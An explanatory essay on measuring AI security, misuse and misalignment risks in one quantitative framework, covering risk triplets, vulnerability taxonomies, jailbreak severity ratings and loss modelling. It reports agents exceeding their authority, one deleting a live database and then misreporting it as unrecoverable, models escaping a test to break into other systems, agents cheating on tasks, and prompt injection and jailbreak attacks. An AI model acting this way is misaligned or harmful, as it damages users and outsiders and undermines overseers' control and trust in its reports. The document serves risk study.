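# Quantifying AI Security Risks and Long-Term AI Safety Risks in One Framework

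## Security flaws, misuse and misalignment, and what it means to quantify a risk

Quantitative risk assessment estimates how often harmful events will happen and how much damage they will do. Engineers have applied it to nuclear reactors since the 1970s, and banks and insurers rely on versions of it. Two groups now want to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Security teams look for weaknesses in AI systems that companies already run, and try to estimate what those weaknesses could cost. Safety researchers study how likely people are to use AI to cause catastrophic harm, and how likely AI systems are to act against their developers' intentions. The two groups have mostly used different methods and units, so a company or government with one budget for both has no obvious way to compare their findings.

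Suppose a company rents out an AI agent, a language model that can act through software tools. The agent reads the email of the company's customers and writes and runs code for them.

Suppose an outsider sends a customer an email with a hidden instruction for the agent to forward the customer's files to a strange address. The agent cannot reliably tell text it should read from instructions it should follow, so it sends the files. Security specialists call this attack prompt injection. The agent's susceptibility to it is a *security flaw*, a weakness in an AI system that an outsider can exploit. Another security flaw is susceptibility to data poisoning, in which an attacker adds corrupted examples to a model's training data.

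Now suppose a criminal rents the agent like any other customer and uses it to break into other firms' networks. This is *misuse*, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. The AI company Anthropic describes a real case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

Suppose an honest customer asks an AI agent to repair a failing program, and the agent finds a colleague's password and uses it to get into a server that was off limits. Nobody attacked the agent or meant any harm. This is *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. Small cases are common. The OECD's news-monitoring entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, documented nearly 700 instances of chatbots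 and agents ignoring instructions, evading safeguards or deceiving users, including unauthorized deletions of email and files.

### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? An answer to all three is a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the whole list of triplets,

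R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N.

They distinguished risk from *hazard*, a source of possible harm. The ocean is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk, but crossing it in a liner is a small one because the liner is a safeguard. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, apply the distinction to AI, which exposes a weakness in much published work. A test score showing that a model can write working attack code describes a hazard. To get from the score to a risk, an analyst needs a *risk scenario*, a chain of events leading from the hazard to a harm. The scenario specifies who would use the code, against whom, past which defences, and with what result. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model and object when developers publish them as if they were its output.

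Suppose the company draws up such a list for its agent. The figures below are invented, and they count the losses of everyone affected.

| Scenario | Times per year | Loss each time | Expected annual loss | Times per year that a loss at least this large occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted email makes the agent leak customer files | 0.5 | $200,000 | $100,000 | 0.551 |
| Criminal customer uses the agent to attack other firms | 0.05 | $2 million | $100,000 | 0.051 |
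| Agent, pursuing a task, disables a network that many firms share | 0.001 | $100 million | $100,000 | 0.001 |

*Expected annual loss* is how often a harmful event occurs in a year multiplied by its average cost. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, an engineering textbook chapter, gives the same calculation for a single scenario, in euros per year. The measure is popular because it is a single number, it can be added across scenarios (here to $300,000), and a manager can compare it with the cost of a safeguard.

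It also makes the three rows look interchangeable. The company can pay for an occasional leak out of its ordinary budget. The network accident will probably never happen, but if it does, no ordinary budget will cover it. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the formula "probability times consequence" for this reason and preferred to define risk as probability *and* consequence. Their remedy is in the last column of the table. Adding up the frequencies from the bottom row up and plotting the sums against the size of the loss produces a risk curve, which shows how often to expect a loss of any given size or worse. A probability distribution over losses gives similar information, as the chance of each possible total for the year. The expected annual loss is only the average of that distribution.

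They considered even a curve insufficient, because the frequencies that go into it are uncertain too. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge. Chance variation makes the next toss of a fair coin unpredictable, however well one knows the coin. A bent coin lands heads with a definite frequency that nobody knows yet, but more tosses will reveal it.

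The difference matters to an insurer. If a hundred firms each suffer a data leak about once in ten years, at a rate well established from past records, an insurer covering all of them can expect about ten leaks a year and will usually see between four and sixteen. Now suppose the hundred firms all run the same new agent, which has a 10% chance of having a defect that causes about one accident per firm per year, and a 90% chance of having no defect. The expected frequency for each firm is again one in ten years, but the insurer will face either about a hundred claims a year or none. Pooling the firms evens out chance variation, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about whether the defect exists. One year of records would almost certainly resolve that uncertainty, whereas individual leaks would remain unpredictable however many years of records the insurer had.

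Kaplan and Garrick dealt with this by replacing the single probability in each triplet with a distribution over possible frequencies. The risk then becomes a family of curves, and an analyst can say, for example, "we are 90% confident that losses above $1 million come no more often than once in ten years". For AI, most of the uncertainty is of the bent-coin kind. Touzet and colleagues list the reasons: there is little historical record, outside researchers have limited access to the models, and developers train these systems on data instead of assembling them from designed parts, so there is no blueprint for predicting their behaviour.

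Some people think it is wrong to put numbers on risks we understand this poorly. *On how to conceptualise and describe risk* cites Stirling, who in 2007 called risk assessment irrational, unscientific and potentially misleading when nobody has strong knowledge of the probabilities and outcomes. Kaplan and Garrick had argued the opposite, that probability is meant for exactly those situations where data are scarce. They seem right that one may state a probability on thin evidence, because whoever decides whether to release the agent will act on some guess about its dangers, written down or not. But they also held that two rational observers with the same evidence must arrive at the same probabilities, which is hard to believe when the evidence is a handful of incidents and some laboratory tests. Two competent analysts who start from different assumptions can produce estimates that differ by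 a factor of a hundred, and a reader who sees only one of them can reasonably feel misled.

Critics of the big American reactor study of 1975 raised a related complaint, that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a row called "other" with its own probability. If nothing in that row has happened in all the years of operation so far, an analyst can use this as evidence in Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Those years provided some evidence for reactors, but AI agents have a much shorter record, and developers replace the underlying models so often that a year without such an event with an old model is weak evidence about its successor.

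### Safety, security and the place of misuse

Many industries separated safety from security long before AI. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that safety work traditionally protects the surroundings from the system, while security work protects the system from attackers. In the nuclear field, states negotiated separately over accidents and malicious acts, so the rules on sharing information came to differ between the two.

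AI research adopted the same split between safety and security. The US National Science Foundation ran a grant programme on safe learning systems that explicitly excluded research on defending them against adversaries, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded under another programme. The US standards institute, NIST, lists "safe" and "secure" as two characteristics of trustworthy AI. It refers readers to transport and healthcare for safety, and to its own cybersecurity framework for security.

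Safety and security also use different tools. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates this with a message sent over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, the sender attaches a checksum, a number computed from the message, and the receiver computes it again. The checksum is useless against an attacker who alters the message, because the attacker can attach a new one. To detect deliberate changes, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. Unlike noise, attackers look for weak points, so security specialists tend to plan for the worst case, while safety engineers work with probabilities.

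Lin and colleagues trace the phrase "AI safety" to worries, prominent from the mid-2000s, about hypothetical machines with human or superhuman intelligence. "Safety" then meant protecting humanity from such machines, whatever made them dangerous. The term has since widened. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers malicious use, malfunctions (including possible loss of control) and effects on society at large, according to a summary by the policy institute IISD.

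Misuse does not fit neatly under either safety or security. Qi and colleagues separate the two fields by what needs protection, which makes the criminal who rents the agent a safety problem, because the harm falls on the outside world. Lin and colleagues separate them by whether anyone intends the harm, which makes the same criminal a security problem. But their definition of AI security concerns attacks on an AI system's data, algorithms or operations, and this criminal attacks none of those and simply uses the agent as a paying customer. As Grey and Segerie (2025) observe in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, an AI system may function exactly as designed while someone misuses it. Lin and colleagues place misuse where the two fields overlap. That is reasonable as a diagram, but in an organization with one team for each field, it doesn't settle which team should estimate the risk.

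A dispute about jailbreaks shows how the division between security and safety affects the measurement of risk. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request so that a model trained to refuse it complies. Critics of jailbreak research say that the bomb-making advice people extract this way is naive and impractical, so the successful attack matters little. Qi and colleagues reply that, from a security perspective, refusal is a critical property of the system, and breaking it is a failure regardless of whether the advice is useful. Both sides can be right, because Qi and colleagues are counting defeated safeguards while the critics are counting people hurt. Combining the two counts requires a model of how often a defeated safeguard leads to people being hurt.

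The same scenario could also be counted twice. The planted email starts as an attack on the agent and ends as a loss to the customer, so a security team and a safety team with separate lists could both enter it. Kaplan and Garrick required the scenarios on a list to be mutually exclusive. An analyst can remove most of the overlap by sorting scenarios according to whether they start with an outsider who exploits the system, a user who means harm, or the system's own conduct. Some scenarios still fit more than one category, such as a criminal customer who jailbreaks the agent first, and the analyst has to assign each of them to one row and keep it there.

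### "Near-term" and "long-term"

Researchers have also divided the subject by time. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) described one camp concerned with immediate problems, such as privacy and biased algorithms, and another concerned with later, less certain ones, such as machines with broad superhuman abilities. They thought this split was a mistake because current choices about research and policy could shape the long-term outcome, and because people working on present problems could use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning.

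In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate distinctions: how capable the AI system has to be, when its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Authors switch between these distinctions even within a single definition. One author quoted in the paper defines near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced.

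This confusion has led people to argue past each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded with a survey suggesting that experts did not expect such AI soon, but Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think that Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and how tractable the problem was to work on at the time.

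In practice, a risk can also be near-term by one of the four distinctions and long-term by another. A crude algorithm in use today could entrench an injustice for generations, which makes the risk near-term by capability and long-term by effect. Prompt injection is already a problem, and there is little uncertainty about it, but its consequences would be extreme if an agent that reads email also controlled a power station.

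Prunkl and Whittlestone's list is more useful for quantifying these risks than the labels it replaces, because each item has a place in Kaplan and Garrick's scheme. The capability a system needs is a step in the scenario. The date determines which year's frequency the analyst is estimating. Certainty corresponds to the width of the distribution over frequencies, and extremity is the consequence. At least in theory, none of the four needs a separate method.

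Events have weakened the division of risks by date. *Loss of control*, meaning an AI system acting outside anyone's effective control with no clear way to regain it, used to be firmly a long-term concern. But in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into another company's systems. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers regard this as the first real instance of loss of control. Anthropic has disclosed four break-ins by its own models.

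The number of such events depends heavily on the definition. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, which the British government's AI Security Institute funds, counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the June figure. But that count includes systems that lied or ignored instructions, and most people would not call a chatbot's lie a loss of control. It also relies on reports, so it will rise with use and publicity even if the agents behave no worse. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) suggests grading events by severity and persistence, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. On such a scale, the events recorded so far fall short of the strict grade, which most worries safety researchers. The two groups' concerns now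 differ mainly in severity and evidence.

### The same quantity in the same unit

A single framework covers security flaws, misuse and misalignment only if an analyst can estimate the same quantity, in the same unit, for all three. The natural candidate is the quantity in the table's last column, which is how many times a year a loss of a given size or worse occurs, with a range that reflects the uncertainty in the estimate. Losses can be measured in units other than money. Kaplan and Garrick allowed for several types of damage at once, such as deaths and property, each with its own axis. The framework must use the same axes for a leaked file as for a runaway agent.

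The estimates must also cover harm to the same people. A security team normally estimates what a flaw would cost the company. But the criminal customer's victims are mostly strangers to the company, and a severe case of misalignment could harm people who have never heard of it. Touzet and colleagues decided against using ISO 31000, a widely used international standard, partly because it covers risks to an organization, while the risks of advanced AI extend to society. An estimate in dollars per year for one company can't be meaningfully added to one in dollars per year for the whole world, even though the units look similar.

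A very uncertain estimate, such as a range from once in ten years to once in ten thousand years, can still pass this test because it is in the right unit and new evidence can narrow it. A rating of "critical", a count of successful jailbreaks or a score on a hacking benchmark does not pass until someone has worked out how much harm per year it implies.

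## How security practitioners classify, score and price AI vulnerabilities

When a security team learns of a software weakness, it usually classifies the weakness, scores its severity and, if it has to justify a budget, estimates what the weakness will cost. During 2025 and 2026, security firms, researchers and AI developers adapted each of these steps to AI systems. Only the cost estimate is expressed in losses per year, the unit that a joint framework needs, but it depends on what the team chose to classify.

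### Classifying the flaw

A risk model covers only the hazards on its list, so leaving a hazard out has the same effect as setting its frequency to zero, even if nobody intended that.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), written for the networking company Cisco, groups attacks under 19 attacker objectives, such as hijacking a system's goal or violating data privacy. It divides these objectives into 40 techniques and 112 more specific subtechniques. It classifies the planted email that makes an agent leak files as an "indirect prompt injection", under goal hijacking. A second list covers 25 types of harmful content, from malware to unauthorized medical advice.

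Chang and colleagues define AI safety partly as keeping a system's behaviour in line with human values, but the first version of their framework left out most misalignment. It had one list of things attackers do and another of things a model might write. Neither list covers an agent that finds a colleague's password and logs into a forbidden server with no attacker involved.

Nine months later, Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* filled the gap by adding an objective called "agentic autonomy failures", with three techniques. An agent shows excessive agency when it exceeds the authority it was given, goal drift when it takes up a different goal on its own, and reward hacking when it games the measure of its success. An event counts as goal hijacking if an analyst can identify an outside instruction that redirected the agent, and as an autonomy failure otherwise. This gives each event one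 place on the list, which largely prevents double counting.

Cisco also wrote detailed rules for borderline cases, which treat an agent that strays briefly and corrects itself differently from one that strays until a user steps in. If someone fully reverses the damage, Cisco may stop counting the event as a harmful outcome but still records it as a violation of authority. The scheme can therefore count violations and harms separately. A loss model needs both counts, because the number of harms divided by the number of violations is the chance that a violation causes harm.

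Another change is less helpful for pricing. Cisco merged jailbreaks into goal hijacking because the two attacks use many of the same tricks and researchers often disagreed about which label applied. This makes sense for a team building a detector, but an analyst estimating losses has to separate them again, because a prompt injection typically harms the customer whose agent was attacked, while a jailbreak typically lets the customer harm somebody else. The analyst can still do this with the revised scheme because its lower levels record where the malicious input came from.

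The three new headings describe how an agent misbehaves during a task. In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a live database despite repeated orders to change nothing, then wrongly reported that nobody could restore it. Cisco classifies this incident as excessive agency. None of the headings mentions deception, either of users after the fact or of developers during testing, though deception worries safety researchers more than most other failures do.

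*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) presents the AI System Threat Vector Taxonomy, a list of threats designed specifically for estimating losses. It groups 53 threats into nine domains: misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial inputs, biases, unreliable outputs, drift, supply chain and theft of intellectual property. It then maps each domain to one or more kinds of business loss: confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputation. For example, if an attacker reconstructs personal data from a model, engineers see a privacy breach, but much of the company's loss comes from fines. A finance department needs the mapping to make much use of the engineers' report.

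No domain in the taxonomy covers misalignment. "Unreliable outputs" comes closest, since it includes failures without outside manipulation, but its five threats concern what a model writes, such as invented facts and bad summaries. Huwyler tested the taxonomy on 133 incidents reported between May and November 2025 and could classify every one. This is weak evidence that the taxonomy is complete, because someone determined to classify an incident can usually find a category for it. Misuse accounted for 81 of the incidents and unreliable outputs for 36, but Huwyler counts prompt injection as misuse, which is broader than the usual sense of the term.

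In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) at the research institute RAND identified 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI systems. They examined the systems part by part, from training data to user interfaces, instead of starting from the attacker. They consider vulnerabilities in the training data the most dangerous, because poisoned data can leave weaknesses that persist through later deployments. They cover only security weaknesses, not agents that go wrong without an adversary. But they trace many of these weaknesses to the data and to the objectives that developers train models to pursue, and misalignment can have the same origins. Improving either may therefore reduce both kinds of risk, and a budget that counts only the security benefit would then undervalue the work.

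Alhajjar and colleagues also found that developers can only partly patch many of these flaws. A patch for ordinary software often closes a hole completely, while a repair to an AI system more often lowers the rate at which attacks succeed. After researchers reported a jailbreak of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, the company trained a filter that blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, according to Resilient Cyber's article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* The same article describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of such safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt. It is therefore more useful to measure how often attacks on an AI flaw succeed than to label the flaw "patched" or "unpatched".

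### Scoring its severity

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet, whether the attack requires a password or a victim who clicks on something, and how badly it would damage the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. A published formula turns the answers into a score. Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in 2021 in a very widely used logging component, scored 10.

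CVSS measures how severe a flaw is, but not how likely attackers are to exploit it. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing what to fix by CVSS score alone worked no better than choosing at random. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has stopped basing federal repair requirements on CVSS. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, a team that uses EPSS can cover the same risk with one-eighth of the repair work.

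AI developers are building a counterpart to CVSS for jailbreaks. The need for one became clear in June 2026, when the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reportedly got past its safeguards and had it find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic then showed that several weaker models could do the same. The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to discuss how serious the jailbreak was.

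The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. It covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and the Forum is taking comments until 21 December, according to Kumari, in *Explained*. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four dimensions, each rated from zero to three:

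| Dimension | A rating of zero | A rating of three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing tools and models already offer | About what the model could do with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs a skilled person to steer it | A novice can run it, largely automatically |
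| Ease of discovery | Takes large sums, privileged access or special infrastructure to find | Anyone can look it up |

The first two dimensions make up "severity" and the last two "likelihood". The framework combines them into an overall rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets upper and lower limits on that rating. A jailbreak that is easy to find and use still rates low if it gives attackers only what they could get elsewhere. This rule is sensible because capability gain corresponds to *uplift*, the increase in an attacker's reach, volume or success that comes from using AI, and a jailbreak with no uplift causes no additional harm.

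Because the comparison is with existing tools, the baseline changes as those tools improve. Anthropic, which published a similar draft in July 2026, illustrates this with Log4Shell. A jailbreak that let a model find that flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have rated as serious. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the capability gain is zero, because every scanner detects it.

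A moving baseline helps a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it makes the ratings a bad record of total risk. Suppose criminals with existing tools break into 100 firms a year, and a new jailbreak would let them break into 20 more. The rating reflects only those 20. If, two years later, freely available models let the same criminals break into 300 firms a year and the jailbreak adds nothing, its rating falls to the bottom even though break-ins have tripled.

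Ratings from zero to three are also ordinal, meaning that they rank things without measuring the distance between them. A jailbreak rated three for ease of deployment is easier to use than one rated two, but the ratings don't show how much easier. Sums of such ratings therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Suppose one jailbreak is rated three on one dimension and one on another, while a second jailbreak is rated two on both. Each totals four. If the Forum had numbered its levels 0, 1, 10 and 100, which preserves the order, the first would total 101 and the second 20. If it had used 0, 10, 12 and 13, the first would total 23 and the second 24.

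Adding ratings across hazards is worse. Anthropic's draft has levels from 0 to 4, each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, two jailbreaks at level 2 are together less than half as serious as one at level 3. Someone who added their levels would get 4, the level for a critical jailbreak, which is 25 times as serious as one at level 2.

Anthropic also adds points within a single jailbreak, which is easier to defend. If every point on every dimension multiplied the expected harm by the same factor, adding points would be like adding logarithms, and the total would track the harm. But the draft gives no evidence that, for example, a point for discoverability multiplies harm by as much as a point for capability gain.

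The Forum's term "likelihood" may also mislead people. A probability refers to a defined event in a defined period, so people can check it against records. If EPSS gives each of a thousand flaws a 10% chance of exploitation within 30 days, and the estimates are accurate, attackers will exploit about a hundred of them in that time. A score of two for ease of discovery doesn't specify a period or how many people are looking, so it can't be checked against any record. To turn it into a frequency, an analyst would need to know how many attackers want the capability, how many would find the jailbreak in a year, and how often their attacks would then succeed.

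Some measurements of safeguards are more useful for a risk model. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI compared four leading models by the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. An analyst can use that dollar cost to estimate how many criminals could afford the jailbreak, although it isn't a probability either.

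Even a perfect rating of the jailbreak would not account for where the model is running. A technique that does little damage on a customer-service chatbot could do a great deal on an agent that controls a company's servers. Resilient Cyber expects most organizations to skip adjusting scores to their own circumstances, as they did with CVSS.

#### A composite score that includes misalignment

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, attempted something broader than a jailbreak rating: one score for every kind of AI failure, including misalignment. They drew on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,200 reported incidents, and sorted the failures into 29 groups. Each group gets a likelihood *L* from 0 to 5, based on how its number of incidents ranks against the others, and an impact *I* of up to 5. A formula converts the product into a number between 0 and 1:

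U = 1 − e^(−k·L·I).

The published scores correspond to a *k* of 0.12. The final score is 35% of U plus a weighted sum of five ratings for the setting, such as how exposed the system is to the public and how much oversight it has. For a general-purpose assistant open to the public, the weighted sum is about 0.44 for every group.

| Group | Incidents | L | I | U | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
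| Prompt injection | 42 | 5 | 4 | 0.909 | 0.756 |
| "Reinforcement misalignment" | 12 | 1 | 5 | 0.451 | 0.595 |
| Excessive trust caused by the interface | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.000 | 0.438 |

Muhammad and colleagues deserve credit for listing misalignment alongside prompt injection and for publishing their weights, so anyone can check the arithmetic. But the scores can't be used as estimates of risk. A group with a likelihood of zero would have an expected loss of zero, yet it still gets 0.438, more than half the highest score on the list. They also wanted severe combinations to escalate disproportionately, but the curve does the opposite. Raising L × I from 5 to 10 adds 0.25 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04.

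The treatment of misalignment has deeper problems. Ranking groups by reported incidents puts rare events near the bottom, however bad they might be. The impact score should compensate for this, but it stops at five. Leaks of personal data and physical injuries already get a five, so nothing worse can score higher. The incident counts are also doubtful. Muhammad and colleagues say they assigned each of the 1,200 or more incidents to one group, but their counts for the 29 groups add up to 624.

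CORTEX includes a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which draws many random values for each uncertain input to obtain a distribution for the result. CORTEX varies the likelihood and impact ratings by up to 10% in either direction and produces a range of scores. These scores still have no unit, and the 10% variation is far smaller than the real uncertainty about how often an AI system will fail.

### Pricing the loss

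Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR, is a widely used method for estimating cyber losses in money. It models risk as loss event frequency and loss magnitude, as Huwyler summarizes it. An analyst can usually estimate the frequency from the number of attempts a year and the share that succeed. The magnitude includes direct costs, such as investigating and repairing the damage, and the costs of other people's reactions, such as lawsuits, fines and lost customers.

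Suppose a large company runs an email agent that faces 10,000 injection attempts a year, and 0.5% of them succeed and cause a loss. That makes 50 loss events a year.

The losses vary a great deal. Analysts often describe them with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Suppose the median loss is $20,000 and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1.5. A loss one standard deviation above the median is then about 4.5 times as large, and a loss one standard deviation below it is 4.5 times as small, so roughly two-thirds of losses fall between $4,500 and $90,000. The average is

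$20,000 × e^(1.5²/2) ≈ $61,600.

Multiplying the average loss by 50 events a year gives an expected annual loss of about $3.1 million. Using the median loss of $20,000 instead would give $1 million and miss two-thirds of the expected loss. The average is far above the median because a few losses are very large. On these assumptions, the worst tenth of events, about five a year, cause 59% of the expected loss.

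The company can estimate how much its total annual loss will vary by simulating a year thousands of times. In each simulation, a program draws a number of successful attacks, draws a loss for each one and adds up the losses. The results form a distribution of annual totals. If events occur independently, the standard deviation of the annual total is about $1.3 million, and about one year in five includes a single loss above $1 million.

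The company can also draw the risk curve that Kaplan and Garrick recommended. The last column keeps the median at $20,000 but raises the standard deviation of the logarithm from 1.5 to 2.

| Loss from one event | Times per year, standard deviation 1.5 | Times per year, standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | 7.1 | 10.5 |
| $1 million or more | 0.23 | 1.3 |
| $10 million or more | 0.0009 | 0.047 |
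| Expected annual loss | $3.1 million | $7.4 million |

The estimated frequency of a loss of $10 million or more rises from about once in 1,200 years to about once in 21 years. The two versions would be hard to tell apart from a modest number of past claims, because they have the same typical loss and differ mainly in the size of the largest losses. The estimated frequency of very large losses therefore depends heavily on an assumption that the company can barely check, and the problem becomes much worse for catastrophic losses.

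The expected annual loss is still useful for comparing safeguards. Suppose a filter would halve the success rate, reducing the expected loss to about $1.5 million. Suppose also that requiring human approval for large transfers and exports would cap any single loss at $100,000, reducing the expected loss to about $1.7 million. By expected loss alone, the filter is slightly better. But with the filter, the company would still suffer a loss above $1 million about once in nine years, while the approval rule would prevent such losses. If a loss of that size would threaten the company, it should probably choose the approval rule. The company could not make this comparison using any combination of zero-to-three ratings.

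The success rate is the weakest input. The security company Gray Swan tests how often prompt injection succeeds against a model within 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results ranging from 2.3% for one of Google's Gemini 4 models to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, those results would correspond to rates of about 0.16% and 17% per attack. Replacing the invented 0.5% with these rates gives expected annual losses of roughly $1 million and $107 million.

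Neither figure is a forecast. Gray Swan's attackers try hard to break the models, whereas many real attempts are crude, and a compromised agent doesn't always cause a loss. Attempts also aren't independent, since an attacker who finds a wording that works will reuse it. But the range shows that the choice of model can matter more than anything else in the calculation.

Uncertainty about the rate also raises the expected loss. Suppose the company considers 0.1%, 0.5% and 2.5% equally plausible. The middle value is still 0.5%, but the average is just over 1%, so the expected annual loss rises from $3.1 million to about $6.4 million. A company that enters only its best guess will underestimate the risk. Thorough analysts draw the success rate at random for each simulated year as well, which keeps uncertainty about the rate separate from chance.

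### Applying the method to misalignment

The same arithmetic and simulation work without an attacker. An analyst starts with the number of tasks an agent performs in a year instead of the number of attack attempts, then multiplies it by the share of tasks in which the agent does something harmful that nobody authorized, and by the average loss. Some of the inputs already exist as frequencies per trial, like the rate of successful injections. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of test runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, and iAfrica gives results from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But cheating on a task often causes no loss, and the tests don't measure how often it does or how large the loss would be.

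For ordinary cyberattacks, companies and insurers can fill that gap with past claims. AI incidents have left much less data. *Position* (2024), a paper on vulnerability disclosure, argues that neither the reporting methods of cybersecurity nor those for other AI failures suit AI security, and that people should start collecting incident data now. The gap is even harder to fill for misalignment. CORTEX has only 12 incidents in its misalignment group, and Huwyler notes that companies often don't disclose internal failures, which probably applies to cases where an agent quietly exceeded its authority. Even a complete record would consist mostly of small losses, such as deleted files, and a distribution fitted to those would be a poor guide to the losses from a severe loss of control.

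An analyst using FAIR must also know whose losses to count. Huwyler's five categories describe losses to one organization, which works for the injection example because most of the damage reaches the company directly or through lawsuits and fines. It works less well for a misaligned agent, because much of the harm could fall on outsiders who are never compensated.

The third difficulty is that misalignment has nothing like software security's catalogues of known flaws. A typical catalogue entry names a product, the affected versions and the defect. A company can check how many of its machines run those versions, and EPSS can learn from which entries attackers exploited. Jailbreaks fit this system poorly. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that researchers who discover one have no safe and reliable way to tell the developer. But a jailbreak is at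 least a specific technique that someone can report and test. "Goal drift" names a kind of behaviour, so nobody can search a model for it as they would search a server for an outdated program. Estimating how often it occurs requires observing what the model does.

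## Estimating losses from misuse: from test scores to annual damage

Criminals were breaking into companies long before AI could help them, so an analyst estimating losses from misuse can start from existing records and estimate only what AI adds. Most of the evidence about AI consists of test scores, and the hard part is converting them into estimates of damage.

SaferAI, a research organization that works on AI risk management, published a method for doing this in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method in general. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, they calculate

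annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

The arithmetic is close to FAIR's, but it counts the losses of every victim in the world instead of one company's. It also separates the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes, because AI could bring in new attackers or let existing ones work faster. The figures in the following example are invented.

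| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Probability of success | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 | 1 |
| Expected annual damage | $20 million | $54 million | 2.7 |

AI adds $34 million to annual losses here. How much of that comes from the extra attackers depends on the order of the changes. Raising the number of attackers adds $4 million if it is done first, and $9 million if it is done last, after attempts and success rates have gone up.

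Ratios avoid the problem, since 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.7 in any order. Murray and colleagues therefore take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and then calculate each factor's share of that sum. In the example, the extra attackers account for 18% of the rise, and attempts and success for 41% each. This is a simple case of the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that credits each member of a team with its average contribution over all the orders in which the members could have joined.

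### Scenarios, factors and baselines

The first of the method's six steps is to choose scenarios. Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, which is too many to model. They removed the unrealistic ones, merged near-duplicates and favoured attacks that have been common. Nine scenarios remained, ranging from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to a state agency that steals missile designs.

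They also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. This was a sensible use of limited time, but the nine scenarios are therefore not a fair sample of cybercrime, and a finding that AI raises the risk in most of them is partly a result of how they were selected.

In the second step, they break each scenario into factors that a specialist could estimate. They model the probability of success in the most detail. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue, groups hacking methods under 14 objectives, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. An objective becomes a step in the model only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail.

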